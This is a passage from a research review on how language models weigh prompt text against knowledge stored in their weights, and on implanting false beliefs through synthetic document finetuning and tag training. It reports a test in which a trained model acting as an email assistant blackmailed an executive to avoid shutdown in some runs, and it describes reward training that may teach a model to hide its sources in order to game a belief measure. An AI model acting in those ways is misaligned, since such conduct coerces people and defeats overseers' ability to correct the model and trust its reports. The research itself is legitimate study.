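Retrieval is most useful when the stored answer is wrong or out of date, but the passage then contradicts the weights. Early experiments gave very different results on which one models follow. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in the passage and found that models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A passage with one name replaced may be less coherent, while Xie and colleagues used fluent text written to support the new answer.

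When a prompt contains several sources, models can favour the ones that agree with the answer stored in their weights. A lot of evidence can overcome this bias. In a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted the models' resistance better than how well known it was. This is surprising, since one might expect a model to give up an answer most easily when its training data disagreed about it. It is also a problem for retrieval, because people often use it for facts that change.

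Following a retrieved passage can also make a model miss questions it could have answered from its weights. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that called for its stored knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. A model that always follows the text it is given will pick up the text's errors as well as its new information, so the better policy depends on the task and on how reliable the source is. A model can also answer from a false passage without treating it as true in general, so repeating the passage is weaker evidence of belief than it may seem.

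Conflict affects some recent models much more than others. In a version of the brandade test, Banerjee and colleagues added a second sentence with background information that either was true or contradicted world knowledge. When it contradicted world knowledge, GLM-5.2's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still usually gave the answer the text supported, but were less likely to cite all the lines that supported it.

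Researchers have also looked inside models for the mechanism that determines which source they use. Some attention heads seemed to favour the context and others stored knowledge, which suggested that adjusting a few heads could control the choice. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that the same heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that they could control the choice more stably through the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Moving these vectors along a single direction shifted models between the stored answer and the one in the prompt, across different datasets and kinds of fact.

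Lou and colleagues found this direction using simple factual conflicts, then applied it to harder tasks in which models had to take information or rules from retrieved documents. It consistently improved how well models from four families used the documents. The adjustment changes a model's activations as it runs but not its weights, so the models could already use the retrieved text better than they did without the adjustment.

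## The same knowledge as text and as weights: what a model can do with each

A model has stored a fact if it can recite the fact in roughly the words of its training text. It can use the fact if it can also recall it in reverse, combine it with other facts or apply it to a new case. For example, a model that has stored the sentence about Zorvathine can finish it when given the first half. A model that can use the fact can also name Zorvathine when asked which metal melts in the cold, or work out that a Zorvathine spoon would melt in a Siberian winter.

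Large models can easily memorise a small set of documents word for word, as *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) points out, but using what they have stored is harder. What a model can do with a fact depends heavily on whether the fact is in its prompt or in its weights. Text in the prompt draws on the model's reachable ability, while training on the text changes its unaided ability.

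### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The table shows how often the largest model answered new questions correctly after fine-tuning, and how often it did so without fine-tuning when the fact was in the prompt.

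| Order of the fact | Fine-tuned, same order | Fine-tuned, opposite order | In the prompt, opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50% is partly due to strict marking, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are real failures, because when the fine-tuned model was given a description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models and more facts didn't help, and neither did adding other people whose facts appeared in both orders.

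Berglund and colleagues also tested knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. However, Llama models without such training were also better at naming the parent than the child.

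The failure follows from what next-token training rewards. For a sentence in which A comes before B, training reduces the loss

−log P(A) − log P(B | A)

The first term makes A more likely in general, and the second makes B more likely after A. No term depends on P(A | B). Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by changing only what the network computes when it processes "Daphne Barrington", so that the vectors for her name carry information about the film. When a question starts with the film, the network processes different tokens, and lowering the loss did not require those tokens to bring up her name. Berglund and colleagues offer this only as a sketch of an explanation. It fits the view that feed-forward layers store links from keys to values but not back. Berglund and colleagues also note that the direct edits of Meng and colleagues work in only one direction.

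When the sentence is in the prompt, the order of the name and the film hardly matters. Attention can match the film in the question to the film in the sentence and retrieve the name beside it. The model makes this connection after reading the question, whereas to answer from its weights, it must already have learned the connection in training.

If the missing term is the problem, training can supply it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored 0%. So weights can hold a fact in a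 way that lets a model recall it in either direction, but ordinary training on one order doesn't achieve this.

### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

A model can also fail when the question runs in the same direction as the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to show them what such questions look like, and tested them on the other half.

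| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of facts | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answer few questions about them. They did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but still answered only 33% of those questions correctly. A model with 682 million weights that saw every biography 1,350 times did no better.

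A fixed order lets the model predict each fact without linking it to the person's name. By the time it has to predict the employer, it has read the name, birth date, birth city, university and subject. The data have 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date and a city together almost always identify one person. Gradient descent reinforces any combination of clues that predicts the right employer, whether or not they include the name, but a question provides only the name.

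Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by training simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five varied and shuffled biographies, it was almost always correct before the model had read any of the six facts. Shuffling sometimes puts the employer first, where the name is the only clue, so the model has to link the employer to the name. This explains why changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording.

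Adding varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people who had only one, so not every fact needs its own variations. Mixing the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6% with only one biography per person. In both cases, the model was trained to go from a name to a fact while it was still storing the facts.

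A model may struggle to use a fact in the next step of a problem even when it can retrieve that fact. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could state every person's birth month and fine-tuned them to say whether the month was even. After 25,000 examples, the models still failed for people outside the fine-tuning data. In a similar test, models had to compare two people on an attribute with 100 ranked values, and their accuracy was still close to chance after 2.5 million examples.

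The models succeeded at such tasks when they learned to write the relevant fact before answering. Writing "October" puts the month in the context, where the model can use it like any other text in its prompt. Writing facts first didn't help the models find a person from a list of attributes. Accuracy stayed near zero because they couldn't retrieve the name. GPT-4 had similar weaknesses in 2023, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on examples of this kind in May 2024.

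### The same data in the prompt and in fine-tuning

A fair comparison of the two routes gives the model the same data each way. Berglund and colleagues had trained on thousands of sentences but put only one fact to be reversed in each prompt, along with three solved examples. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a closer comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either put the whole training set in the model's prompt or fine-tuned the model on that set and asked the questions without the set in the prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt contained a random eighth of the documents, because longer prompts confused the model and many documents repeated the same facts. They scored the model by which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability, without showing it the options.

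On the dataset of Berglund and colleagues, accuracy on reversed questions was near the maximum with the data in the prompt and near zero after fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had seen at the ends of training sentences, which belonged to other people. Its score therefore reflects a bias toward those names as well as a missing link between description and name.

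The gap was smaller on the other datasets, which used invented words:

- Comparisons: The model learned 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose the correct reversal over a contradictory one. It did better with the data in the prompt, but by less than on the celebrity data.
- Syllogisms: There were 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", and the model had to pick the right conclusion from six. Fine-tuning brought it above chance, but it did much better with the data in the prompt.
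- A hierarchy of categories: Lampinen and colleagues took facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects and replaced the words, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". They wrote 2,200 short documents from these facts. The prompt had a modest advantage on reworded facts and a larger one on reversals and syllogisms.

Fine-tuning did better than chance on the syllogisms, perhaps because word associations sometimes lead to the right conclusion. After "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may give "All X include Z" a high probability without using any logic. Word associations fail for most other forms of syllogism.

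Fine-tuning alone also produced some correct reversals in the hierarchy. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may have learned elsewhere that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds. The near-total failure of reversal therefore seems to apply mainly to isolated facts. New facts about a subject the model already knows may be easier for it to use than the celebrity experiment suggests, although this would need testing.

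Putting the data in the prompt doesn't always help. In one test, the training data stated only which larger category a category belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. It did hardly better with the data in the prompt than after fine-tuning. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the data in its prompt than when fine-tuned on some tests, including the syllogisms. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the larger model's accuracy with the data in its prompt fell considerably. The advantage of text in the prompt depends on how well the model can handle long and unfamiliar material.

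The number of examples also matters. In a preliminary experiment, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With few examples, it generally did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. As the number of examples grew, its results from fine-tuning improved steadily, while its results from prompting stayed about the same.

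All these results come from Gemini models. Other researchers had seen the separate effects in several other models, so the general pattern probably isn't limited to Gemini.

### Doing the inferences before training

Since the model could draw the right conclusions from data in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write such conclusions and added them to the fine-tuning data. They used two kinds of prompt. One contained a single sentence and asked for rewordings and reversals of it. The other contained the whole dataset and asked for everything that followed from one document combined with the rest.

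Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did almost as well on the celebrity reversals as putting the data in the original model's prompt, and it did better on the comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy tests. It even helped with reworded questions that needed no inference. The test with only one fact per category remained hard. The smaller Flash-8B model also benefited, although it was worse at using long prompts.

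This procedure added no outside information. The training text already implied that glon are less dangerous than femp, but that conclusion still had to be inferred. When the text is in the prompt, the model makes such inferences as each question arrives. During plain fine-tuning, the model doesn't make them, because gradient descent mostly strengthens the connections stated in the text, in the order they are stated. When the training data also contain the conclusions, the model can use the facts at least as flexibly from its weights as from the prompt. O'Neill and colleagues applied the same idea when they wrote the Zorvathine fact into weights using varied examples, including consequences and contrasts.

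Adding inferences to the training data requires someone to anticipate which ones will be useful. The prompt for single sentences included an example of a reversal, so it isn't surprising that the new data contained many reversals. When a fact is combined with everything else a model knows, it has more consequences than any training set can list. A model with the fact in its prompt can at least try to work out a consequence that nobody foresaw.

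Lampinen and colleagues also got better results when they split the enlarged documents into separate sentences for training, because information in the context had made the model store less of the same information in its weights. If a document states a fact and then rewords it, the model can predict the second version by looking back at the first. The loss on the second version is then already low, so the weights change very little. After the split, the model can't see the first version and has to rely on its weights.

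### Retrieval against training on real documents

The first broad comparison on real documents favoured retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested three models with about 7 billion weights each. They either added passages retrieved from Wikipedia to the prompt or fine-tuned the models on the same text by next-token prediction. On five subjects from MMLU, each tested with and without worked examples, retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons. The two exceptions were both for Llama 2, and the differences were small.

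The models had probably seen much of the MMLU material in pretraining, so Ovadia and colleagues also wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events from August to November 2023, which were too recent to be in the pretraining data. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Unaided | With retrieval | Fine-tuned on the text | Fine-tuned on text and ten paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
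| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Training on the plain text improved two models only slightly and lowered Llama 2's accuracy to below chance. Training on paraphrases raised accuracy, and more paraphrases raised it further, but retrieval remained far more accurate. With retrieval, the fine-tuned models did worse than the original models.

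The test suited retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage in the collection. A search had one clear passage to find, and the model rarely had to combine it with others. The fine-tuning was also light by later standards, with ten paraphrases of each passage and at most five rounds of training.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, showed how much more varied text can achieve. They started with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, and used a method called EntiGraph to turn them into 455 million tokens:

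1. GPT-4 lists the important people, places and ideas in a document.
2. It then writes a new text about how two or three of them are related in that document.
3. It repeats the second step for many different pairs and triples.

This produces variety because the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the list. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Each new text presents the facts from a different starting point and often joins facts that were pages apart in the original. Simply rewording the documents helped less and less as the amount of text grew. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, reports that the researchers stopped rewording at 38 million tokens, when EntiGraph was clearly ahead.

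Training Llama 3 8B on the synthetic EntiGraph text raised its closed-book accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the documents from 39.5% to 56.2%. This gain was 80% of what the original model gained from having the documents available when it answered. Each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points. After further training to follow instructions, the model could also summarize the books given only a title and an author. Unlike in the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, combining training with retrieval worked better than retrieval alone.

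GPT-4 was much stronger than Llama 3 8B, the model that learned from its text, so some of the gain may come from connections that Llama 3 8B couldn't have found by itself. Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, used a model's own ability to reason in context.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, closed the remaining gap with retrieval. They first tried four existing ways of generating text, including EntiGraph, with up to 700 million tokens. All four levelled off below retrieval, and the best was 4.6% less accurate in relative terms. They then mixed generated documents with an equal amount of generated questions and explained answers. On the same collection of articles and books, this brought Llama 3.1 8B to 67.0% accuracy, a relative gain of 2.6% over retrieval. Telling the generator to focus each document on a particular question raised the gain to 4.4%.

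Han and colleagues think that the documents mainly supply facts, while the questions mainly teach a model how to recall them. Their evidence is that a model trained on documents about the stories did better on those stories when questions about unrelated medical records were mixed in, although questions about the stories themselves worked best. Training on short answers without the explanations gave poor results. At test time, the model also wrote a brief explanation before its answer, so it could bring a stored fact into its context before using it.

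The method beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and subject (fiction, medicine or finance). The exception was Qwen3 8B on financial documents. Retrieval with the trained models gave a relative gain of 9.1% over retrieval with the original models.

These results show that closed-book answers can be better than those of a working retrieval system, but not that facts in the weights are more usable than the right text in the prompt. A retrieval system's score includes the times it finds the wrong passage. The training also took a lot of compute for such a small collection. By the trend Han and colleagues measured, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights would need synthetic text about 102 times as long as the originals to match retrieval, and one with 1.7 billion weights would need text 813 times as long as the originals.

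### One document as text, as an adapter or as both

Tang and colleagues studied LoRA adapters for single documents, which allow a direct comparison of knowledge as text and as weights. For each question, the system finds three passages and can put their text in the prompt, add their adapters to the weights, or do both. The model's unaided ability changes only while the adapters are loaded.

The researchers who introduced these adapters had reported that they beat text in the prompt on several tests with multi-step questions. Tang and colleagues traced much of this advantage to the scoring. The earlier work used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the reference answer) with recall (the share of words in the reference answer that the model gives):

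F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a question about what a singer had fractured in an accident, the reference answer was "her nose". The model with an adapter answered "her nose", for an F1 of 1.0. The model with the text in its prompt answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth". Only two of those ten words match the reference, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. Both answers are right, but the adapters were trained partly on short answers, so they make the model's answers shorter, and extra words lower F1.

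Tang and colleagues instead had another language model judge whether each reply contained the right answer. Its judgments matched people's in 96.7% of 300 cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions. The first set combines four established tests, for which the system had to find the passages itself. The second covers news from 2025, which the models couldn't have learned in training, and the system was always given the right passages.

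| Model and questions | No documents | Text | Adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, established tests | 22.0 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, established tests | 17.9 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, established tests | 27.9 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, news | 8.5 | 64.2 | 13.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, news | 7.2 | 64.0 | 9.2 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 15.8 | 69.8 | 20.3 | 77.2 |

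On the news questions, the adapters alone carried very little of what the passages contained. The largest model did better with adapters than with text on the established tests, but this may be because poor search results harmed its accuracy less as adapters than as text. On two of the four tests, retrieved text made this model less accurate than it was with no documents. When Tang and colleagues replaced every passage with an irrelevant one, models with adapters still did at least as well as models without them.

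Models were also weak at combining evidence from adapters. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage, Qwen2.5 7B answered 20.3% correctly with no documents. Given the correct passages, it answered 32.3% correctly when they were supplied as adapters alone, 67.3% as text alone and 80.7% as both. Text alone did better than adapters alone, although the hope behind the method was that models would combine knowledge in their weights more easily than knowledge in their prompts.

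It is less obvious why document adapters help a model that already has the full text. They may only teach the model how to answer this kind of question. Tang and colleagues tested this with a general adapter trained on questions about many passages. It raised the scores of models with text in several cases. On one of two multi-step tests, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 47.3% with the text and the general adapter, compared with 40.0% with the text and document adapters. In the other five comparisons, text with document adapters scored higher, though once by less than a point. So practice in answering questions explains part of the benefit, but probably not all of it.

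The rest may come from a rough idea of the subject. Adapters for passages from the same article were more alike than adapters for passages from different articles, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The adapters also affected the model's predictions mostly in its last layers. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that an adapter holds the general meaning of a passage but loses many details, which the model can then get from the text.

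A faster version of the method, which uses a second network to produce an adapter directly from a document without separate training, performed worse. The adapters were nearly identical whatever the document contained, and using them alone was not significantly better than having no documents.

Storage is another obstacle. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, each passage's adapter takes up about 6.7 megabytes, so 900 of them fill nearly 6 gigabytes. Loading and swapping adapters can also take longer than having the model read the text.

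The weak results for adapters alone don't show how much the weights could hold with more training. Each adapter was trained for a single round on one rewording of a passage and three question-answer pairs. Yang and colleagues used about 350 tokens of synthetic text per token of the original text, and Han and colleagues used even more. Much of the difference between their results and those for the adapters may therefore come from how many ways the training text stated and connected the facts.

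## Whether the model holds a supplied fact as true

A model can use a fact without treating it as true. If a prompt states that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, a model may write a recipe with that temperature, then switch to the usual 350°F as soon as a user doubts it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured what they call belief depth, which is how far a supplied fact behaves like one that a model learned in pretraining. They tested three things:

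- Use in related reasoning: whether the model applies the fact in tasks that don't mention it.
- Resistance to challenge: whether the model keeps to the fact when it checks itself or when someone argues against it.
- Internal representation: whether the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for true statements.

### What "belief" means here

"Believe" is shorthand here for a pattern of behaviour and activations. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, write that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does.

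The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* objects that models have only belief-like tendencies, which appear in some situations and not in others. Some of the evidence supports this. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the falsehood that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistake in a text stating that law, it identified the law as wrong. Neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" describes this model well. Belief depth describes it better because it comes in degrees and each test has its own score.

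The same post argues that a false fact in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) doesn't give a model a belief, so any test that a prompted model passes has produced a false positive. If this were treated as a rule, no test could show that a prompt had changed a model's belief, so it is more informative to see which tests prompted models pass.

There is no independent way to check these tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether training has implanted a belief takes essentially the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model has one.

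### Twenty-four falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They sorted the facts by how plausible they were, partly using the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
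| Before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

Most of these facts contradict something in the weights, so a model that answers as if a fact were true, without holding it as true, still has a different answer in its weights. Each fact also had a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true.

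They compared three ways of supplying the facts:

- Prompting: Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and the reported results use the most effective one.
- Direct editing: A method called AlphaEdit, which builds on the work of Meng and colleagues, changed weights to match a list of single-sentence claims taken from the description.
- Synthetic document finetuning: A language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, about 20 million tokens in all. Slocum and colleagues trained a LoRA addition on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages, which made the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated answers.

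### Use in related tasks

For the cake fact, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. The budget depends on the fact only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false account or the true one, and ambiguous replies didn't count.

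Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the false facts widely, though they used egregious facts less often in the practical tasks. Training on the cube law even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing did poorly, often implanting only one part or consequence of a fact.

Training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on 40,000 varied documents when the questions were direct, but much worse when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere. This agrees with the earlier results on synthetic text, in which more varied training text made stored facts more usable.

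### Under challenge

Prompted and trained models differed much more when challenged. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact. In a third, a different model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

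Prompted models often abandoned the fact in all three, while the trained models mostly kept it, except when it was egregiously false. Asked to find the error in the Kansas story, the prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment, with 59% against. The trained model still replied that the amendment had passed, and criticised a minor detail instead.

More reasoning did almost nothing to help the trained models recognize implanted facts as false. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, think critically about six of these facts for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between treating a fact as true and treating it as false within its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

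The trained models might have been pretending, so Slocum and colleagues also told a model that hadn't been trained on the false facts to pretend that one was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to examine its own reasoning. It was also much more likely than the trained models to drop subtle facts and facts from before the cutoff when a wrong answer would cause real harm.

The trained models gave up their trained facts more readily when shown documents than when given arguments. When a simulated web search returned a detailed true account, they often switched to it. But on most kinds of fact, a search result supporting the falsehood swayed the original model about as easily. This suggests that models give great weight to authoritative text in their context, whether it is true or false, rather than that the trained beliefs were especially shallow. It also limits what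 the failure of prompting shows, because the system prompt was the least effective of the ways Slocum and colleagues tried to present a detailed account in the context, and the web search was the most effective.

### Learning from documents marked as false

A model can be much less critical of a document in training than at inference. In one experiment, every training document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Models easily recognised such documents as false when asked about them, but training on them still implanted the false facts about as well as it did without the warning, except for the egregious ones.

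Only one of the training methods that Slocum and colleagues tried left the model believing none of the false facts. It used conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend that the false account was true. The researchers suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role rather than how it normally answers.

The falsehood's plausibility to the original model predicted success better. The probability that this model assigned to the false answer in a two-way choice explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests.

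### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether a named airline is a company. They then applied it to statements of the implanted facts and of the true facts that the implanted ones replaced.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that after prompting, as well as after training on documents, the standard probe usually classed the false statement as true and the true one as false. Egregious facts were again the main exception.

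A stricter probe could tell most of the implanted facts apart from genuine knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had left unaltered. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Because the training data labelled other implanted falsehoods as false, the probe could learn whatever they had in common. It caught the prompted facts and most of the trained ones, but missed all the trained facts from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

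A difference in activations doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a fact. The implanted true facts helped to rule out the possibility that the probe merely recognises synthetic text. But the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web pages do, and the probe seemed to rely partly on features for what is normal or unsurprising. The ease with which models abandon prompted facts is therefore stronger evidence that they hold those facts only shallowly.

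### Training a model to accept its prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe whatever fact a user put inside a special tag in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and placed each document after a tag containing its fact. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model learned to write as if the tagged fact were true. The training data also included some true facts, and ordinary instructions with an empty tag, a tag containing an irrelevant fact, or no tag.

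Qwen3-8B was then tested on facts that it hadn't seen in training. The belief rate is the share of replies that act on the supplied fact without naming the prompt as its source anywhere, including in the written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Some of this rise comes from the model mentioning its source less often. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the original model followed the tagged fact in 30% of replies, and in 8% of replies it did so without citing the prompt. After training with 500 documents per fact, these figures were 57% and 32%. The trained model was therefore more likely to follow the fact, and less likely to cite the prompt when it did.

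The original model's habit of naming its source is often a good one. A low belief rate does not prove that the model disbelieves the fact, because a reply that cites the prompt may still treat the fact as true. This caveat matters most for the larger Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it followed the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its replies did so without citing the prompt.

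The result also depends on which facts are tested. In the main experiment, the training and test facts came from the same generator. On facts from two public datasets, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000, compared with about 0.54 and 0.76 on facts from the generator. Each added fact also added 100 documents and made the training run longer, so the increase can't be attributed to the number of facts alone.

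### Push-back and signs of falsity

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 other models on one false fact each. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model with the tag did nearly as well as these models for most kinds of fact, but it resisted challenges less well.

In the push-back test, the user asks whether a statement is accurate, then objects twice and claims that authoritative sources state the opposite. A model passes if it asserts the false fact at the start and still does so at the end. In a run with 80 facts, the original model passed in 0.6% of conversations and the model trained to accept the tag in 47%. The original model's failures include conversations in which it rejected the fact at once, so its score doesn't show how often it asserted the fact and then retracted it.

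Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the network. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a vector in a middle layer would affect the model's output and lists the tokens that the vector promotes most. They counted how many of the top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. In the model trained to accept the tag, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens readings for false and true facts were nearly the same. Models trained on a single false fact averaged 0.006 for their own fact but 0.324 for the other models' facts.

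This is evidence that the trained model wasn't just hiding its disbelief, but the measure has limits. The training also greatly reduced the count for false statements in a system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so part of the effect wasn't specific to the tag. Before any further training, a fact's count also didn't predict whether the model would keep to that fact when challenged.

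### Training against a measure of belief

Sutradhar and Roger added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded the model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag or the system prompt. This raised the belief rate on several tests and the push-back score from 47% to 55%, but slightly lowered results on questions that took the true fact for granted.

They warn that this makes their main measure harder to trust. The reward and the belief rate both depend on whether the model names its source, so the model could have learned not to mention the prompt without coming to believe the fact more strongly. In one early run, the belief rate reached 1.0 while the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing. The main tests used different questions from those in training, and the reward didn't use the Jacobian lens, but neither precaution removes the problem entirely.

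### How deeply a prompt can reach

Slocum and colleagues' results support the view that a prompt does not change a model's own view, if "own view" means what the model would answer unaided. In the Kansas reply, for example, the prompted model gave a figure of 59%, which was not in the false account. It must have got the figure from its weights, which had kept the true result while the prompt stated the opposite. The model trained on documents no longer gave the true result, even when told that its training had included something false.

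But their results don't set a general limit on prompts. Sutradhar and Roger put the same facts in the same tag and got very different behaviour depending on the model's weights. Without the tag, the model trained at their chosen learning rate believed the false facts only as much as the untrained model did. The training had changed how the model responds to a fact in its prompt, but not its unaided answers about the facts in the test. In the terms used earlier, it had increased the model's capacity to learn from context, so how deeply a fact in the prompt affects a model depends on how its weights were trained.

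A model that behaves as if a fact were true may still not act on it in more complicated situations. Sutradhar and Roger tested a Qwen3.6-27B model, trained with both stages, as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs when a tagged fact stated that the situation was real, and in 13 of 120 runs without the fact, which isn't a clear difference. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed facts about its own situation.

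### Accepting things that don't exist

Training a falsehood into the weights can also weaken a model's unaided ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The table shows the average probability the models gave to "real" over "fictional".

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
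|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to accept facts in the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models trained on one false fact still recognised real things but became much more likely to accept invented ones as real. They were better at rejecting famous fiction such as Hogwarts, to which they gave an average probability of 0.063 of being real. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports a related effect inside the network, where such training made it harder for a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones.

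The model with the tag lost less of this ability, although it had trained on far more falsehoods. This may be because its training tied each falsehood to a tag, or because it also trained on ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers.

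## How long knowledge in the weights lasts

A model can hold a fact firmly and still lose it when it learns the next one. The durability of a piece of knowledge is how well it survives later events, and four of these matter here:

- the end of the conversation
- further training on other data
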